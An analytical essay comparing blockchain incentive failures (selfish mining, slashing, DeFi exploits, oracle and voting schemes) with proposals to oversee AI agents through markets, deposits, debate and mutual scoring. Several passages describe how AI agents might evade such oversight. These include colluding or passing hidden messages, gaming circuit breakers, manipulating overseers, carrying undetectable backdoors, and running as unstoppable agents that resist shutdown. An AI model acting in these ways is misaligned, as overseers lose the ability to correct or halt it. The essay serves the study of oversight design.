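# What failed blockchain incentive designs show about overseeing AI through incentives

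## Blockchain incentives and AI oversight by mechanism

Oversight by mechanism is the attempt to keep AI systems honest or safe through rules that reward or penalize what participants do or report, including markets and structured contests, instead of through direct inspection alone. The idea attracts researchers because capable AI systems increasingly do work that their overseers cannot check line by line, and a system that benefits from being honest might need less checking. Blockchains, the networks behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, have used a similar idea since 2009, paying and fining strangers to give them a selfish reason to run a shared system honestly. Because blockchains hold real money and anyone may join, people have attacked them constantly, and much of that history is on public record.

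### How a blockchain pays strangers to be honest

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions. Many computers keep a copy of it, and no bank or government has final authority over its contents. Somebody still has to decide which payments are valid and in what order they happened. The order matters because a buyer who owns 10 coins can send the same 10 to two sellers, but only one of those payments can be valid. Without a bank to settle the question from its own records, a blockchain relies on strangers, who may lie.

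Bitcoin relies on proof of work, which *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (Wijewardhana, Vidanagamachchi and Arachchilage, 2024) illustrates with a payment of 10 bitcoins from Alice to Bob. The payment goes out to the whole network, where participants called miners gather it with other waiting payments into a block. They then race to solve a puzzle by running the block through a scrambling formula repeatedly, changing one number each time, until the output falls below a target. Finding a solution takes an enormous amount of computation, but checking one takes almost none. When a miner named Jane finds a solution, she publishes the block, and the others check it and start on the next one, which contains a fingerprint computed from Jane's block. Anyone who wanted to alter Alice's payment later would have to redo the puzzle for that block and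 every block after it, and overtake the other miners, because miners follow the longest version of the ledger.

Jane receives newly created bitcoins, plus the fees that users attach to their payments. This money covers machines and electricity, which few people would supply for nothing. Miners receive it only if the others accept their block, so a miner who includes a forged payment earns nothing and still has to pay for the electricity.

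Many later networks, including Ethereum, use a deposit instead of the puzzle, a system called proof of stake. Validators are participants who are paid to check and order transactions; in proof of work, they are called miners. Under proof of stake, each validator locks up money (the stake) as a guarantee of good conduct. If a validator provably misbehaves, for example by signing two conflicting versions of the ledger, the network slashes the stake, meaning it confiscates some or all of it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the standard security argument that cheating is unprofitable when the expected loss from slashing exceeds the gain.

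Ethereum also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money by fixed rules. Exchanges and lenders built from these programs make up decentralised finance, or DeFi. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) describe flash loans in *SoK*, a survey of DeFi attacks. These loans, which have no real counterpart in ordinary banking, let anyone borrow huge sums for the length of a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay by the end of it, the whole transaction fails and the loan is undone.

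A smart contract cannot access information outside its blockchain, so it relies on a source called an oracle to supply facts such as a price or an election result. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

Some oracles therefore pay people to agree on the answer. The essay *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* recounts a case from 2020, when users of Omen, a prediction market on Ethereum, traded $1.45 million on whether Joe Biden would win the US presidential election. The market's own oracle, which collected answers from anonymous users, failed to reach a result, so the question passed to Kleros, a blockchain court. Jurors staked tokens to take part and could earn a reward by choosing the winning side. They did not deliberate,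 and each had a reason to pick whatever answer they expected the others to pick (a Schelling point, in game theory). On 20 December 2020 they settled on Biden, which was both the true answer and the obvious one to agree on.

Blockchain projects often make collective decisions by token voting, in which voters have influence in proportion to the tokens they hold. In a March 2021 poll at The Graph, a data service, a technical proposal won 99.72 percent of the tokens cast, which does not show what share of voters supported it. The poll was non-binding, and a council of stakeholder groups delayed the change for some days while it considered late objections.

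### What an incentive proof assumes

A mechanism is incentive-compatible when following its rules is each participant's most profitable choice. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They require that an agent do best by reporting its abilities and aims truthfully and then doing what the designer recommends. The mechanism must also deter the agent from lying in its report in order to disobey the recommendation.

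A small invented game shows how a penalty can produce this property. Two validators, A and B, each earn a fee of 2 for following the rules. A validator who breaks them earns 6 instead and reduces the other's payoff by 5. In the lower half of the table, each validator has also staked 10, which the network always confiscates if that validator breaks the rules. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

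| | B follows the rules | B breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No stake: A follows | 2, 2 | −3, 6 |
| No stake: A breaks | 6, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Stake of 10: A follows | 2, 2 | −3, −4 |
| Stake of 10: A breaks | −4, −3 | −9, −9 |

Without stakes, A gets 4 more by breaking the rules than by following them, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both break the rules and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2. With stakes, breaking the rules leaves A worse off by 6, whatever B does, so the mechanism is now incentive-compatible. It stays so even if the network misses some offenders, as long as the chance of getting caught is above 40 percent, because the expected loss of 10 times that chance is then greater than the gain of 4.

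The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to the game in the table, which gives each validator two possible actions. Real participants have more. Bitcoin's rules tell a miner to publish a new block immediately, but a miner can withhold it while rivals waste their effort, a tactic Wijewardhana and colleagues describe as selfish mining. A table with only two actions can't show whether a third would be more profitable. The gap between the actions modeled and those available may be wider for AI systems. Bergemann and colleagues start from a designer who knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do, and in their model an agent can understate its ability but not overstate it.

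The table also leaves out any profit A can make elsewhere. Suppose A can make 7 outside the mechanism by breaking the rules, perhaps by betting on the price of a token. Breaking them now leaves A with 3 instead of −4, while following them still pays 2, so A does better by breaking them. The stake is as large as before, but the mechanism was not designed to account for the outside profit. One source of such profit is the job itself, because whoever orders transactions can insert, omit or rearrange them for personal gain. The money available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

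Finally, each validator in the table decides alone. In a different version of the game, the damage falls on ordinary users and the network slashes a validator only on the other's testimony. Two validators who trust each other, or who secretly have the same owner, can then both break the rules, say nothing and take 6 each.

### Three ways to lose the money

News reports usually describe a blockchain project's loss of users' funds as a "hack", a term that covers largely unrelated events. Researchers use finer categories. *Mapping the DeFi crime landscape* (2023), for example, separates attacks on the technology from attacks that manipulate economic incentives. Judging incentive designs requires distinguishing three kinds of loss.

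A design has an incentive flaw when its rules reward harm. Euler Finance, a lending market, was solvent at 08:56 UTC on 13 March 2023 and $197 million short four minutes later. Lending contracts commonly offer a discount to anyone who takes over a failing loan, so that outsiders clear up bad debt quickly. At Euler, a borrower could profit by making their own loan fail and collecting the discount, using a flash loan for capital. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a study of the causes of 50 large attacks, that the code ran as its developers intended and that the flaw was in what they intended.

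A code flaw is a programming mistake in which the rules are sound but the program does not follow them. Truebit Protocol lost $26.44 million in the first half of 2026 because an old contract did not check whether a sum exceeded the largest number it could store.

Key theft leaves both the rules and the code intact. The attacker steals the secret key that authorises payments and signs as its owner. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from the Ronin Network after obtaining the keys of five of its nine validators. The thieves signed with those keys, so the five validators did not weigh a bribe against a penalty.

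Two datasets help show how much of the record belongs to each kind. Rezaei and colleagues chose 50 attacks, with losses of about $1.09 billion, from 337 reports covering 2022 to early 2025. They included only cases involving a weakness in a smart contract, which leaves out plain key theft. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) also covers key theft. Its 218 incidents between 1 January 2022 and 27 March 2026 include thefts from centralised exchanges and account for about $7.76 billion in losses. Beyer, who works at an audit firm, has no category for incentive flaws, so the closest categories, price manipulation, flash-loan attacks and captured votes, are used instead. The rows below merge categories that both works list separately.

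| Kind of loss | Rezaei and colleagues: 50 attacks, $1.09 billion | Beyer: 218 incidents, $7.76 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive flaw | 12 (flawed economic design) | 53 at most; $1.14 billion |
| Code flaw | 14 | 58 (logic, arithmetic and re-entry errors); $0.84 billion |
| Key theft and deceived or disloyal insiders | 5 | 57; $3.41 billion |
| Everything else, such as botched upgrades and unchecked inputs | 19 | 50; $2.38 billion |

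Both columns put incentive flaws at about a quarter of incidents. The agreement is partly luck, because the categories differ and their boundaries are unclear. Of the 12 design failures in the smaller list, seven involved pricing formulas that an attacker could manipulate and four involved records that contradicted each other. Only Euler is labeled a perverse incentive, though it accounts for nearly a fifth of the money. Even Euler was not purely an incentive failure, since a missing check in one function helped the attacker. A generous count could add four attacks on price feeds and three on voting systems, for a total of 19 of the 50. The list also counts the 16 July 2024 theft from the trading service LI.FI twice, so its exact percentages are unreliable.

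Key theft causes the largest losses. In Beyer's data, twelve cases of phishing and other deception cost $1.51 billion, nearly all of it in a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 135 incidents and $939.86 million in losses from 1 January to 29 June 2026. Two thefts, from Kelp DAO ($292 million) and Drift Protocol ($285 million), account for 61 percent of those losses. One began with a compromised verifier that ran outside the blockchain, and the other with compromised signing authority.

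Economic attacks are smaller and more numerous. In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 276 attacks between October 2020 and March 2026 in which somebody manipulated a price or another economic quantity that a contract relied on. These attacks cost $524 million in total, or roughly $1.9 million each, compared with $42 million for the average stolen key in Beyer's data. Zhou and colleagues gathered 181 incidents from April 2018 to April 2022, worth $3.24 billion. Weaknesses in protocol design already played a part in 40 percent of them and weaknesses in contract code in 42 percent, with some overlap. In *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, Hu and Ruan (2026) see a long shift from attacks on networks towards abuse of the economics of programs. That fairly describes how attackers' methods have developed, but the largest sums still go to people who steal or misuse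 a signature.

Only the incentive flaws are direct evidence about oversight by mechanism. Stolen keys and overflow bugs are evidence about key security and software testing. The counts include only failures, so they cannot show how likely a particular design is to fail. They also cover only thefts, but an incentive scheme can fail without one, for instance when validators stop checking or voters sell their votes. Evidence on those failures has to come from studies of mining, oracles and voting.

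### The proposals for AI, and what they resemble

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) traces the proposal to Irving and colleagues (2018). The debaters narrow a hard question until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

Other schemes require AI agents, or the firms that run them, to post deposits that they forfeit for bad work. Under *TAO* (2025), anyone who claims a result from a neural network puts down a deposit, any challenger does the same, and the loser forfeits theirs. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes a design by Supra in which each AI agent that feeds facts to a blockchain must lock up a stake and earn a reputation.

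Prediction markets let traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a forecast. A decision market uses such prices to choose between courses of action. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes replacing a judge with market making among AI traders, in the hope that agents rewarded trade by trade have less to gain from long-term scheming. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes whole economies of AI agents with four layers of defence: market design first, then the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation.

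In mutual scoring, a participant's reward depends on what the other participants report. *TRUST* (2025) pays auditors who vote correctly on pieces of an AI system's reasoning and sometimes slashes those who vote incorrectly. A later version, *TRUST* (2026), defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus. Bergemann and colleagues study mutual scoring theoretically, with AI agents that report on each other. They note that raising an AI system's reward, unlike a human's, need not cost money.

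Each of these oversight mechanisms has a fairly close counterpart on a blockchain. The counterpart of debate is the challenge game, which accepts a claim unless someone disputes it. It settles disputes step by step before a weak judge, usually a smart contract.

| Oversight proposal | Closest blockchain mechanism | What both rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Challenge game | An opponent who finds the false step and a judge who can check that step |
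| Deposits posted by AI agents | Validator stakes and slashing | A penalty larger than the gain from cheating |
| Prediction markets | Market prices that serve as oracles | Traders who profit by correcting a wrong price |
| Decision markets | Token voting | People with money at risk who choose well for everyone else |
| Mutual scoring | Oracles and juries that pay for agreement, such as Kleros | Independent reports that converge on the truth |

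AI oversight resembles blockchain incentives most closely when it uses deposits, because some AI services already use the blockchain version. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* lists three systems (EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn) in which providers of AI answers stake money and face slashing if a random recheck goes against them. Debate is less similar because the contestants usually compete for a reward in training and have no money of their own to lose.

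## Three views of what the record shows

People who have compared the two fields disagree about how much can be learned from blockchains about overseeing AI. Some think that well-designed incentives can keep capable AI agents in check, and that blockchains are the place to learn how to design them. Others think the same history shows that incentives fail without human institutions around them. A more sceptical group thinks the history is little evidence either way, because developers can inspect, retrain and switch off an AI system, which nobody can do to an anonymous trader.

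### Incentives can constrain capable agents

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made an early case for learning from blockchains in a July 2016 essay. He thought that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers were working on the same problem of using a simple system with rigid rules to regulate a complex, clever system that nobody can fully predict.

Buterin found it useful to compare AI safety with blockchain design because in both, the controller is less intelligent than what it is trying to control. In AI safety, developers write a fixed goal for a machine. An AI ordered to cure cancer might kill everyone, since that would leave no cancer, and if its developers ruled out killing, it might freeze everyone instead. On a blockchain, a fixed program pays validators, who can make side deals and invent strategies. As an illustration, Buterin described AI safety as minds with an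 IQ of 150 trying to control minds at 6,000, and blockchain design as programs at 5 trying to control people at 150. Anyone can already observe what happens on blockchains under this mismatch.

Several of Buterin's suggestions came from an attack weeks earlier that had drained money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. One was to build in delays, because the fund's rules had imposed a long wait on every action, which gave Ethereum's users time to consider a rescue. Another was to appoint curators with enough power to save a fund from an attack, but not enough to do more than moderate damage if they turned on it. He also recommended formal verification, in which a computer proves facts about a program. It can't prove that a program is honest in general, because nobody can write down everything that honesty involves. But it can prove that a certain kind of action never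 happens in under seven days, or that curators can vote to block it for 48 hours. He ranked redundancy as the most important lesson, with separate teams building overlapping parts so that one team's mistake does not affect the whole system.

None of these four safeguards is an incentive. They would slow down even an attacker who cared nothing for money, and two of them depend on people stepping in. Buterin also saw promise in markets, including schemes that give a market just enough power to stop a colluding majority and leave everything else to a vote. He also wanted blockchain designers to borrow from AI safety research, which had studied agents that commit to running published code and give better treatment to those that make the same commitment. That could help in games like the earlier one without stakes, where both validators did worse than they could have. Buterin pointed out that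 smart contracts made such commitments practical.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a much more detailed scheme in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of lesser agents instead of a single system. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator puts the report together. No agent could have written it alone, so testing each agent's safety separately would miss what the group can do. They see a market as a way to govern the group, because overseers can see and regulate dealings between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one.

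An agent would enter this market under a cryptographic identity that links it, and any agents it helped to create, to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would place a bond in escrow. A smart contract would hold the payment and set the limits of the job, such as how much computing power the agent may use and which data it may not touch. Since a smart contract can't assess the quality of a piece of analysis, an AI judge would pass or fail the work. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the bond would go to whoever was harmed or to an insurance pool.

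Other rules deal with harm that builds up across the whole market. Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group hoarding resources. Responses could range from higher fees for a single fast-moving agent to a pause on all non-essential activity. The proposal would also tax side effects. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay a fee that rises with the overlap. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95 percent redundant and very low for a new, checkable one.

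Tomašev and colleagues combine the market with other safeguards. They require each agent to be aligned (trained to act on human values and intentions) and interruptible before it may trade, and they add monitoring and regulation. They expect these layers to be robust together, provided their failures are largely uncorrelated. But if the trading agent, the judge and the overseer all run on similar models, one trick might defeat all of them. Allen and colleagues raise this worry about AI economies in general, noting that prompts that break one model's safeguards often work on others.

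Competition is another weak point. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, though they admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, gives a reason for optimism about AI agents in particular. It suggests that formal rules and digital currencies may coordinate AI agents more easily than they coordinate people, whose motives are more complicated. The paper presents this as a conjecture. Its example, the use of AI in supply chains and logistics, is weak support because software that plans deliveries has no incentive to outwit the company that runs it.

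The same paper describes how an auction might settle competing demands. Every user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and bids for computing time, data or tools. The aim is an outcome in which nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a standard of fairness the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test. Equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent can bid more skilfully. In early studies the paper cites, stronger AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A separate currency would also partly separate the agents' market from the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues want this because of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently set off a market collapse faster than people could react.

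A bolder proposal is *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme plan from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA argues that work on secure dealings between agents can proceed before anyone has solved alignment, even if the agents are "stupid" or "misaligned". The agents would use cryptography to prove that they ran a computation correctly, or to compute on data without decrypting it. Secure hardware can do similar jobs and is more practical today, but its guarantees are weaker. For instance, a lender's agent might prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after deciding on the loan.

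ARIA plans to test these tools in an Arena with multi-million-pound prize funds. Agents will score points for completing tasks and for following the security policies that come with them. Red teams will enter solely to make other agents break their policies. ARIA reasons that tools are unlikely to be secure if nobody has attacked them in live conditions, and the blockchain record supports this. However, the Arena may not attract attackers as determined as those who target blockchains, because its prizes will be much smaller than the $624 million that thieves took from the Ronin Network.

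*Scaling Trust* is also weaker support for incentives than it first appears, because its confidence rests mainly on mathematics and hardware. Between November 2025 and February 2026, ARIA dropped the game theory of AI as a core part of its research and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. *Scaling Trust* lists the risk that agents with a command of cryptography could collude against humans. It also includes hidden messages among the new abilities that set agents apart from people and older software, so tools for securing honest deals could also help agents make secret ones.

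Allen and colleagues, whose survey Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels edited, offer a more general argument for borrowing from blockchains. Human business depends on unwritten rules, which AI agents don't reliably pick up. An AI lawyer, unlike a human one, needs special training to know that invented citations will ruin an argument. When written rules don't cover a situation, people can usually turn to a court or to the company that runs the platform. Blockchain designers try to rely on such help as little as possible. They spell out each rule, assume that participants will exploit its exact wording, and try to make misconduct mathematically impossible or too expensive. Rules of this kind may therefore suit AI agents.

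The survey also cautions that decentralisation does not by itself strengthen the training and filters that AI developers currently rely on. So far, projects have used it mainly to handle payments between agents. A permanent public record doesn't make a model trustworthy either, because it can preserve the claim that a certain model gave a certain answer but can't establish that the answer is right or even that the model produced it. An agent earns a bad reputation only after it has done damage, so Allen and colleagues favour limits that act earlier, such as spending caps, together with automatic halts. The caution carries extra weight because industry partners help to fund the research initiative behind the survey, and Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a company that works on oracles.

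One step in Allen and colleagues' argument needs more support. They observe that AI agents respond less than people do to financial, legal and reputational concerns, and conclude that designers should attach explicit penalties to bad behaviour. But a penalty deters an agent only if the agent wants to avoid it. They partly address this by limiting the idea to settings where developers design agents to be rational. Evidence is still needed on whether real agents fit that description.

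### Incentives need institutions around them

The fullest critique of relying on incentives alone is *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, by the media scholar Nathan Schneider. He argues that a system built only from economic incentives can't take into account anything else that people care about. Schneider interviewed participants in thirteen blockchain projects and joined several decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run their affairs through smart contracts and votes. He discloses that he owns tokens in many of the projects, and he finds it remarkable that financial networks worth billions can resist fraud without a government to enforce their claims.

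Part of the problem is that one blockchain user can pose as hundreds, so designers usually count tokens instead of people, which gives the rich more say. Attempts to reduce that advantage run into the same problem. Under quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so someone with 100 tokens has 10 votes, only ten times as many as someone with one token. But if the larger holder splits the tokens among 100 false identities, they get 100 votes. The reform helps small holders only if somebody can verify identities. Companies also give power to wealth, as Schneider acknowledges, but they are subject to tax, labour and competition law. A network governed only by incentives lacks that check.

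Schneider also thinks that incentives change how people behave. A juror paid for matching the majority approaches the job differently from one whom a judge keeps reminding of a civic duty. He cites research suggesting that people learn self-interest, partly by studying economics. For AI oversight, this matters most where humans do the scoring or auditing. Whether it applies to an AI model is less clear, because developers can train a model on many things besides payment.

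His third complaint applies more directly to AI. Incentives steer people only towards what the system counts, and Bitcoin's rules leave out pollution. Miners can profit from ignoring their carbon emissions, however large the total becomes. Schneider found a rare moment of accountability in May 2021, when Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop accepting bitcoin because of its use of fossil fuels. The price fell by about 10 percent almost immediately. That check was weak because it depended on one billionaire's decision. An AI system whose reward leaves out some kind of harm presents the same problem, and a larger reward would not fix it.

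Schneider proposes enclosing the market in politics, by which he means public argument about the common good. Incentives would still operate, but within limits that people set on other grounds. State regulation could set these limits, as could cooperatives in which each member has one vote. He also describes Civil, a project to support journalism, where token holders could earn rewards by successfully challenging a newsroom's conduct. A council of prominent journalists with no financial interest in the outcome made the final decision. Civil shut down early, so it is an example of such a design but not evidence that the design can last.

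Schneider's evidence comes from interviews, which can show what participants value and what frustrates them but can't measure how many failures a political body would have prevented. He concedes that governments may be undemocratic and that relying on them heavily could destroy what makes blockchains useful. He therefore proposes using politics only at a few points of leverage and ordinary incentives elsewhere.

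Buterin, who had given Schneider comments on the paper, replied publicly to an earlier version in 2021. He agreed that blockchains should combine economic and political methods, but thought the combination would be hard to get right. In 2018 he had written that rule by wealth was still bad, but his remedy was better "cryptoeconomics", which combines cryptography with economic incentives. By 2021 he wanted voting to depend less on coins and more on proof that a voter is a distinct person or has contributed to the project. He and Schneider disagree less than the title of Schneider's paper suggests, but Schneider would put some decisions beyond the reach of economic incentives, whereas Buterin has looked for mechanisms that produce fairer decisions.

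Security research gives another reason not to rely on incentives alone. A proof that honesty is the most rewarding strategy covers only the strategies in the designer's model, as in the two-action game, and an inventive opponent looks for one that is missing. Allen and colleagues describe this problem with adversarial inputs, which are crafted to fool an AI model. For example, a loan applicant submits a bank statement with hidden text that makes the model see more money than the account holds, while a human reader notices nothing. Researchers have proposed many defences, but attackers who adapted to them have repeatedly broken them, and no general solution exists. These defences were not incentive schemes, so the history doesn't prove that incentives must fail in the same way, but it does show that blocking every attack the designer has thought of gives little assurance of security.

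Tomašev and colleagues expect similar behaviour in agent markets. If a circuit breaker trips at a fixed level of activity, capable agents will learn to stay just below it. They recommend keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This is sensible security practice, but it can weaken deterrence, because participants need to know the rules, or at least have a fair idea of the odds, to work out that honesty is more profitable. In the earlier game with stakes, cheating stopped being profitable once the chance of getting caught passed 40 percent. A validator who believed the chance was 20 percent would cheat, even if it was actually 60 percent.

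Supporters of institutions want people to have the authority to respond when participants invent new strategies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that only automated overseers can keep pace with the volume of dealings between agents, but they add that these overseers can't be effective unless someone can punish offenders, revoke their credentials and expel them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they call for independent human overseers with the power to intervene, and for rules on liability and insurance.

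Those institutions have weaknesses too. A capable system might manipulate its human overseers or give them more decisions than they can review. Any central body strong enough to police a market of AI agents would also be worth capturing, whether by a powerful company or by the agents themselves. The people in an institution can notice a harm that no one thought to penalize, but they may notice it too late, and they can be corrupted in ways that a fixed program can't.

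### The record may carry over poorly

The case for doubting the comparison itself combines points that writers have made separately, often while defending one of the other positions. The participants in an open blockchain network are strangers whose intentions are hidden, and money is almost the only way to influence them. The network's rules are also hard to change. An AI developer can study a model's internal workings, run the same model through thousands of trials and retrain it if the results are bad. The developer also doesn't have to fix its rules in advance, although Buterin's comparison assumed that it did.

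An AI model's operator can also stop the model. Allen and colleagues separate two meanings of "autonomous" that people often conflate when discussing AI and blockchains. A smart contract is autonomous in that outsiders can't easily tamper with it or shut it down, while an AI agent is autonomous in that it can act on its own perception and learning. The agent's operator can still switch off the server, even if the agent has a cryptocurrency wallet that lets it pay for things without asking permission.

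If this is right, the record is a poor guide to whether overseeing AI through incentives would succeed or fail. A theft by an anonymous trader does not show that a developer would lose control of a model it could watch and halt. A deposit that restrains a validator who wants money might not restrain a model with a different goal. Sceptics would rather judge oversight schemes by experiments on AI systems than by analogy with finance.

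Each of the developer's advantages is weaker in practice than in principle. Allen and colleagues report that no method reliably detects a hidden backdoor, even with full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Tomašev and colleagues think that today's tools for reading a model's internal workings can't replace thorough tests of its behaviour.

Shutdown can fail as well. Marino (2025) imagines an owner who tells an AI agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. If the agent acts under a pseudonym and through smart contracts, its victims may be unable to find out who runs it, stop the contracts or recover their money. If the agent itself runs on a decentralised network, there may be no way to disable it. Marino recommends testing agents for such abilities before release and building kill switches into the contracts they create. Allen and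 colleagues discuss the same danger under the name "unstoppable autonomous agents". In experiments they cite, models copied themselves on the machine they were already using but could not spread to outside servers on their own. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Blockchains were designed to avoid human institutions of this kind, and a market that admitted anonymous agents would remove the checks.

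The sceptical position is therefore strongest for a model that works inside one developer's systems, where the developer controls the hardware and can repeat any test. It is much weaker for agents that hold their own money and deal with strangers, because they resemble existing blockchain participants.

### Where the views part

These positions overlap. Buterin has high hopes for incentives, as do Tomašev and colleagues, but they all also want layered defences and people with the power to intervene. Schneider would keep incentives but limit them. The three views differ on how far incentives can be relied on before something else has to take over. That depends on eight questions, most of which the blockchain record can help to answer.

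| Question | Incentives can do most of the work if | Other safeguards must do it if |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | designers can identify the profitable strategies in advance | attackers keep finding strategies that nobody listed |
| Checking | finding cheats pays well enough to keep people looking | checkers give up once cheating becomes rare |
| Judging | judges stay accurate when money depends on the verdict | the parties can fool, bribe or pressure them |
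| Measurement | prices and mutual ratings follow real quality | agents can raise their scores without doing better work |
| Deterrence | the expected penalty exceeds every gain from cheating | agents profit elsewhere or don't mind losing a deposit |
| Collusion | rivals have good reason to expose each other | participants can coordinate in secret or share an owner |
| Repair | a fix closes the weakness without opening another | attackers adapt as fast as designers can respond |
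| Transfer | AI agents react to rewards much as traders do | AI agents want other things, or developers can control them more directly |

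## Can designers foresee the profitable strategies?

A designer can only reward or penalize behaviour that somebody has thought of. Incentives are more dependable if people can work out the profitable ways to break the rules before anyone uses them. On blockchains, people have sometimes managed this. Researchers described the best-known attack on Bitcoin's rewards in 2013, years before a large campaign tried it in public. But in 2020 bidders at the lender MakerDAO won collateral for almost nothing, in conditions its designers had not planned for. And in 2022 the currency TerraUSD collapsed because of a weakness that critics had already described in print.

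### Selfish mining

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a Bitcoin mining pool (a group of miners who share their rewards) with less than half of the mining power could earn more than its share by withholding new blocks, a tactic called selfish mining. In Bitcoin's early years, the usual view had been that the rules were incentive-compatible for any group of that size. They seemed to pay miners in proportion to their computing power, which would leave a pool nothing to gain from breaking them.

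Wijewardhana and colleagues illustrate the tactic with Jane, the honest miner from the earlier example, and Kevin, who runs a selfish pool. Kevin's pool has found three blocks and kept them secret, while the honest miners have added only one to the public ledger. When Jane finds another, Kevin publishes all three of his. His version of the ledger is now the longest, so everyone switches to it, and the honest miners lose the rewards for both of their blocks.

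Kevin also takes a risk. If he has only one secret block when Jane finds hers, he publishes it at once and the network has two versions of equal length. The next block breaks the tie. If Kevin's pool finds it, the pool earns the reward for both blocks. If an honest miner finds it while building on Kevin's block, each side earns one reward. If an honest miner finds it while building on Jane's, Kevin gets nothing. Both sides waste work under this strategy, but a large enough pool wastes a smaller share of its work than the honest miners do. Bitcoin makes its puzzle easier when blocks arrive too slowly, so in the long run a pool's income depends on its share of the blocks that survive.

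Whether selfish mining pays depends on two numbers. Alpha (α) is the pool's share of all mining power, and gamma (γ) is the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block in a tie. For a pool with less than half of the power, Eyal and Sirer found that the strategy beats honest mining when α is greater than

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

They also derived the pool's share of all rewards:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

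If a pool has 40 percent of the mining power and no honest miners support its branch in a tie, α is 0.4 and γ is 0. The numerator is then 0.1664 and the denominator is 0.344, so the pool earns about 48 percent of the rewards instead of 40. The table applies both formulas to other cases.

| Honest miners who follow the pool in a tie (γ) | Share of power above which withholding pays | Rewards for a pool with 25% of the power | Rewards for a pool with 40% of the power |
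|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 19.5% | 48.4% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 25.0% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 30.5% | 56.7% |

Eyal and Sirer thought that γ in Bitcoin could be close to 1, because a pool could fill the network with fake participants that passed on its blocks first. A pool of any size could then profit. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied versions, which would set γ to 1/2 and raise the threshold to a quarter. They still considered the danger urgent because some pools were already larger than that. They warned that miners would join a selfish pool for the higher pay until it held a majority and controlled the currency.

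Bitcoin has not collapsed in this way, and six years later other researchers wrote that nobody had observed selfish mining in practice. Eyal and Sirer predicted the strategy better than they predicted its use. One reason may be that withholding blocks loses money until the puzzle gets easier, and Bitcoin adjusts the puzzle about every two weeks. Some miners may also have stayed honest to protect the system that pays them. Eyal and Sirer considered that possibility but guessed that such miners were few.

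### Qubic's campaign against Monero

A large public test came in August 2025, when a blockchain network called Qubic directed its miners to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. Qubic advertised the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025) checked both claims in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*.

The researchers had to work out which blocks were Qubic's, because Monero blocks don't name the miner. They found patterns in a spare data field that Qubic's software filled in a recognisable way, and used them to label 13,000 blocks. Data that Monero users had separately collected from Qubic's network traffic confirmed all but 11 of those labels. Qubic also released keys each week that let outsiders later verify which rewards it had received. In the final count, the researchers attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic,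 an average share of 23.38 percent.

Qubic's share of Monero's mining power approached or briefly passed 50 percent in a few hours, but it never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week. The campaign still disrupted Monero. When the network discards a competing branch of the ledger, which is called a reorganisation, the branch is almost always one block long. While Qubic was most active, the discarded branches became longer and more common, so more transactions that had looked settled could be undone.

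Lee and Kim identified ten periods of sustained withholding. In those periods Qubic had an estimated 28.33 percent of the mining power but only 25.75 percent of the surviving blocks. Almost no honest miners built on its blocks in a tie, so γ was close to zero. At that value, a pool needs a third of the mining power to profit from withholding, and the 2013 formula gives a pool of Qubic's size 24.6 percent of the rewards. Anyone who had put these numbers into the formula beforehand would have expected a loss.

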